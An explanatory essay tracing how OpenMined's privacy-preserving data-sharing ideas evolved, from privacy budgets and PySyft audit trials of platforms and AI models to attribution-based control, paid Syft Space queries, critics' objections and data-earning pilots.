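A privacy budget deals with this by counting the combined effect of all requests. OpenMined's *Remote Data Science Part 2* describes a PyGrid interface in which the owner allocates a budget to each researcher. Suppose Rachel has a budget of ε = 2 and asks how many patients carry a certain mutation, which uses 0.5 of it. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/0.5 = 2, and a true count of 130 might come back as 128 or 133. Four such questions use up the budget. Without a limit, she could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, shrinking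 the noise to about a tenth. The four steps in the 0.9 tutorial include no budget, so they depend on Owen's judgment.

The records stay where they are, as in the 2017 plan. Owen's approval replaces the bounty, and his server replaces the blockchain. Dropping the bounty also removed the need to measure what each person's data was worth, which Sonar had never worked out how to do. But Owen now has to read other people's code without pay, so the arrangement works only if he has another reason to help.

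The more important change is who owns the data. Trask had wanted patients to collect their own records and earn money from them. In the tutorial, an institution owns the data, and the patients whose samples make up the dataset neither help approve Rachel's study nor earn money from it.

### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues set out the theory behind this design in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. Trask and colleagues divide this into five parts and compare them to sending a letter. The envelope hides the contents from the carrier (input privacy), and the writer leaves out sensitive details that the recipient should not learn (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote the letter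 (input verification), and an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it (output verification). The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open (flow governance). The main obstacle, which they call the copy problem, is that people who receive a copy of information can usually do what they like with it. Trask made the same argument in 2017 for renting out access to data, but none of the five parts covers payment.

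### Trials with companies and governments

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the first tests of PySyft on social media platforms. The Christchurch Call ran them in 2023 with Dailymotion, Twitter and LinkedIn. The Call is a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand.

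Dailymotion, a French video site, used a secure server to hold data linking each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. It gave outside researchers mock data. The researchers proposed to examine whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion approved the code and let it run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

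The trial showed that outsiders could study a company's private data without a long legal review. The outsiders' finding deserves more caution, because Dailymotion supplied the data and could have refused the question. Beers and Toner note that future versions could include checks to stop companies from deleting records or swapping in a different model before an audit. They also argue that the law should require companies to accept some research they would rather decline. Sonar would have offered reluctant data owners money, but a small bounty is unlikely to persuade a large company to expose its failings.

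In a later trial, the UK AI Safety Institute wanted to test a model from Anthropic without revealing its questions, and Anthropic did not want to hand over the model. OpenMined placed the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that can certify which code it has run. Each side had to approve the code first. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* calls the test small-scale. In place of secret material, it used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released years earlier, and public biology questions. The evaluation took less than two hours, but Beers and Toner expected that the largest models would need much more engineering work.

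In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a version of this test that used real secrets. The auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used PySyft to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on unreleased questions (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

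## Payment for data owners returns, 2025 and 2026

Remote data science let researchers use data they could not see, but it gave the owners no income. Trask and Lacey Strahm, OpenMined's head of policy, brought payment back in their essay *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published it on 23 September 2025. They argue that owners would open up far more data if they controlled each use and were paid for it.

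### Why selling data fails

Anyone who sells data gives the buyer a copy. Suppose a hospital sells a set of scans to a company for $1 million. The company can then undercut the hospital by reselling the scans for less. It can also use them for any purpose, although the hospital may have had only one in mind when it set the price. Trask and Strahm conclude that most owners do better by keeping their data to themselves. They note that even Meta, Apple and Google tend not to sell the data they collect.

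Their remedy resembles the royalties musicians earn each time someone plays their song. Sonar would have paid data owners only for improving a model during training, but with royalties they would be paid whenever someone uses the finished system, so they would also share in its later earnings.

### Attribution-based control

Trask and Strahm's name for the arrangement is attribution-based control. An AI system has it if it meets two criteria:

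- Data owners control which of the system's predictions their data supports.
- Users control which data sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

A hospital could then let its records be used to answer a cancer researcher's questions but not an insurer's, and a medical student could ask for answers drawn only from peer-reviewed journals.

Ordinary neural networks meet neither criterion. OpenMined explains why in a longer position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*. Training adds the adjustments from every example into the same weights, and the parts can't be identified from their sum. A total of 7, for example, could come from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5.

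One way around this is retrieval-augmented generation, which keeps documents in a database outside the model. The system searches the database for passages that bear on a user's question, and the model uses them to write an answer. If an owner removes a document, it no longer appears in later searches, and nobody has to retrain the model.

The other way is to divide the model. A mixture of experts is a network made up of smaller networks, called experts, with a routing step that picks which of them handle each input. If each hospital trained and owned one expert, it could withdraw that expert from predictions it did not want to support.

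Some knowledge would still have to be shared. OpenMined suggests that grammar and arithmetic, which nobody owns, could stay in a common part of the model, while particular facts stay with their sources. Differential privacy might separate the two, because it suppresses whatever appears in only a few sources. The remaining knowledge would go into the common part.

Trask and Strahm call all this "an achievable present reality". In the position paper, OpenMined is more careful and lists three assumptions that make up most of the proposal and still need testing: that privacy filters can separate common knowledge from the rest, that the rest can be divided by owner, and that parts from different owners combine efficiently.

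The existing evidence is encouraging but piecemeal. RETRO, a retrieval system with 7.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-3, which has 175 billion. PATE trains separate models on separate portions of data and combines their votes. Its accuracy on handwritten digits was 98.5% with differential privacy and 99.2% without it. In another experiment on the same task, differential privacy cut accuracy from 98.3% to 90%. Trask and Strahm also cite FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with experts that different owners can train separately. None of these results shows that thousands of owners could join and leave a leading model without harming it.

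To get there, Trask and Strahm want an American government programme like the one that built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The defence research agency DARPA would assemble a prototype, the National Science Foundation would subsidise early users, and the standards agency NIST would write the technical rules.

### How much useful data is there?

The largest training set in Trask and Strahm's list is the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. It contains 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which take up about 180 terabytes at six bytes each. Trask and Strahm put all the data digitised worldwide at about 180 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the worldwide total is a billion times the size of the training set, not a million times as in the essay's title.

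Neither ratio measures useful training data. A two-gigabyte film takes up as much space as roughly 2,500 novels at six bytes per token, and byte counts also include backups, duplicates and machine logs.

OpenMined makes a better comparison in the position paper by counting only text. It estimates that people produce about 150 trillion tokens a day, or 55 quadrillion a year, and says the yearly total is roughly 3,500 times the size of the largest training sets. That total is about 1,800 times Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens. Even the text estimate is doubtful, because OpenMined also estimates that email and instant messages alone produce 1,850 trillion tokens a day, twelve times the total that should include them.

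The argument for private data is stronger when it is based on the kind of data rather than the amount. Hospital records could help a model predict cancer even if they added little to its general ability, and no amount of extra web text would replace them.

### What critics said

Readers of Hacker News, a technology forum, attacked the essay within hours of it appearing there. A user called williamtrask, presumably Andrew Trask, replies as the author in an early version of the thread on frontpage, a site that copies the forum.

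One reader objected that Trask and Strahm treated data as interchangeable. The reader wrote that seventy petabytes of temperature readings would be worse than useless to a language model, because learning to predict them would use up capacity. Trask agreed with the general point, but doubted that 200 terabytes could fully describe the world. He told another reader that a model might learn little from twice as much scraped web text, whereas whole categories, such as health data, were missing.

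Another objection was that it was foolish to expect honest payment from companies that had taken their original training data without paying. Trask answered that attribution-based control would enforce payment, so data owners would not have to trust the companies. It could enforce payment only for data that companies could not get elsewhere, because a company that already had a copy would have no need to join.

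Trask and Strahm had compared the overhead of their privacy methods to that of HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. A reader replied that homomorphic encryption multiplies the computing work. Trask responded that adding encrypted numbers is fast, and that addition is enough to combine updates in federated learning. But he and Strahm also rely on multi-party computation and on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. For a large model, both add far more overhead than HTTPS, so the comparison is misleading.

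The most pointed criticism came from a reader who joked about blackmail, proposing to train a model on encrypted records to link names with cancer diagnoses, then ask it for a list of patients. Trask agreed that encryption alone would not prevent this and said his standard was stricter. Under attribution-based control, a data owner could refuse to support such a prediction, but would first have to recognise the question as harmful.

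Trask told a reader worried about companies getting access to medical and financial records that the proposal "keeps data holders in control". The holder of a medical record is usually a hospital, so the royalties might never reach patients.

### From SyftBox to Syft Space

OpenMined has meanwhile been building similar software. Its *SyftBox* presents a beta version of a network where people find datasets and ask the owners to run code on them. This is remote data science spread across many owners. OpenMined does not mention payment there.

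OpenMined introduces two later products that include payment in *Protocol for Collective Intelligence*. Syft Space is a program that a data owner runs on their own computer or a rented server. The owner adds documents, connects an AI model and creates an endpoint, an address where other people can send questions. SyftHub is a directory of these endpoints. To list one, the owner sends SyftHub a description, a connection address and a summary of the access rules and price, according to *Publishing to SyftHub*, part of an apparently machine-generated guide to Syft Space.

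OpenMined is courting publishers in particular. In *The Rights and Attribution Layer for AI*, it offers them automatic royalties, a connection to publishing systems such as WordPress, and collectives that let them bargain together.

### One paid query

Suppose a medical publisher charges one cent per question. The guide's pages *Querying endpoints* and *Policy types* describe most of the process. OpenMined's *Accounting & Pricing*, written for a related product, Syft Router, explains how the money moves.

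1. A student registers with SyftHub, confirms an email address and receives a signed token that proves their identity.
2. The student's software creates a second token to authorise the payment and sends both to the publisher's Space with the question.
3. The Space checks whether the student may ask questions and has stayed within any limit on their number.
4. The accounting service sets aside one cent from the student's balance.
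5. The Space searches the publisher's articles, selects up to five matching passages by default and gives them to the model, which writes an answer.
6. If the query succeeds, the Space confirms the payment. If it fails, the accounting service releases the cent.

OpenMined runs the accounting service itself, and none of these documents mentions a blockchain. The *SyftHub SDK*, a guide for programmers, shows each user with a balance of credits and a list of transactions. A central ledger suits such small sums, since a public blockchain's fee could easily exceed one cent. But buyers and sellers must trust OpenMined to keep honest accounts, and Sonar was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

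OpenMined gives no figures in these documents for paid queries or owners' earnings, so there is no evidence yet that the market attracts buyers.

| | Sonar, as planned in 2017 | Syft Space and SyftHub, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What is sold | An encrypted gradient for one model | An answer or passages from the owner's documents |
| When payment falls due | After a test shows that the model improved | After a query succeeds |
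| Who sets the price | The buyer offers a bounty, and the owner can set a minimum | The owner sets a price per query |
| Who checks the work | The buyer | The owner's software |
| Who keeps the ledger | A public blockchain | OpenMined's accounting service |

A fixed price per query lets a student question three publishers at once without anyone calculating a Shapley value, but payment no longer depends on quality. In OpenMined's sample code for Syft Router, the seller's software confirms the charge once the model returns any answer, right or wrong. A dissatisfied buyer loses only a few cents and can stop asking.

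### How much control the owner gets

Syft Space meets the two criteria only in part. Its rules can admit or block people by email address, charge them, and limit how often they ask. None of the three types of rule in the guide filters questions by content. A hospital could use these rules to block an insurer's staff, but not to let a researcher ask about treatments while refusing questions about named patients.

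Users can choose which endpoints to query, which comes closer to meeting the second criterion. But the model that writes the answer was already trained on other data. If it is one of OpenAI's models, its answer may draw on sources that neither the user nor the endpoint's owner chose.

Connecting an outside model also weakens OpenMined's promise that data never leaves the owner's control. The Space has to send the passages it finds to the model, so if another company hosts the model, that company receives them. An owner can avoid this by running a model locally.

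The copying problem also returns if an owner lets an endpoint send back the passages themselves. A buyer can request up to 20 passages per query. At one cent a query, 500 queries could yield 10,000 passages for $5, although overlapping results would raise the cost. At 100 queries a minute, a limit the guide gives as an example, this would take five minutes. Returning only written answers slows the copying, but a buyer can still save and resell the answers.

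### What individuals have earned

A Brazilian pilot is a rough test of Trask's hope that ordinary people could earn money from their data. The Milken Institute's *FinTech in Focus* (2026) describes dWallet, which the state-owned technology company Dataprev launched in April 2025 with DrumWave, a Californian data firm. Dataprev administers more than 60 million payroll-loan contracts, and some of its customers can collect data from their everyday transactions in a "data savings account" and accept companies' bids for it.

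Participants have reportedly earned about $50 a month. The Milken Institute cites the news site Rest of World for this figure but does not say how many people earned that much or for how long. At one cent a query, someone using Syft Space would need 5,000 paid queries a month to earn as much.

Paying everyone that much would be difficult. The Milken Institute cites an estimate of $278 billion for the worldwide revenue of data brokers in 2024. Split equally among eight billion people, that would be about $35 each a year, or less than $3 a month. Paying everyone $50 a month would take about 17 times that revenue. AI could create new demand for data, but dWallet is weak evidence of that, because the value of someone's transactions to a bidding company is a poor measure of what they would add to a model.

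### Paying strangers to train a model

The other hope from 2017 was that a blockchain could pay strangers for improving a model. Gauntlet, the 2025 system that paid tokens for updates to a language model, showed that this can work. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards work on AI, and let anyone take part with any hardware. Its developers reported that the model was competitive with conventional training per training step, a measure that leaves out cost and speed.

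Gauntlet also checked for participants who copied other people's work. It assigned each participant a portion of text, then tested whether their update improved the model more on that portion than on other text. Participants who skipped their portion would tend to fail the test.

This method needs the checkers to have the training text, so it does not work for records that must stay with their owner. Gauntlet's participants trained on public web text and earned tokens for their computing power. Gauntlet therefore does not resolve how to check the value of private data on a blockchain without access to the data.
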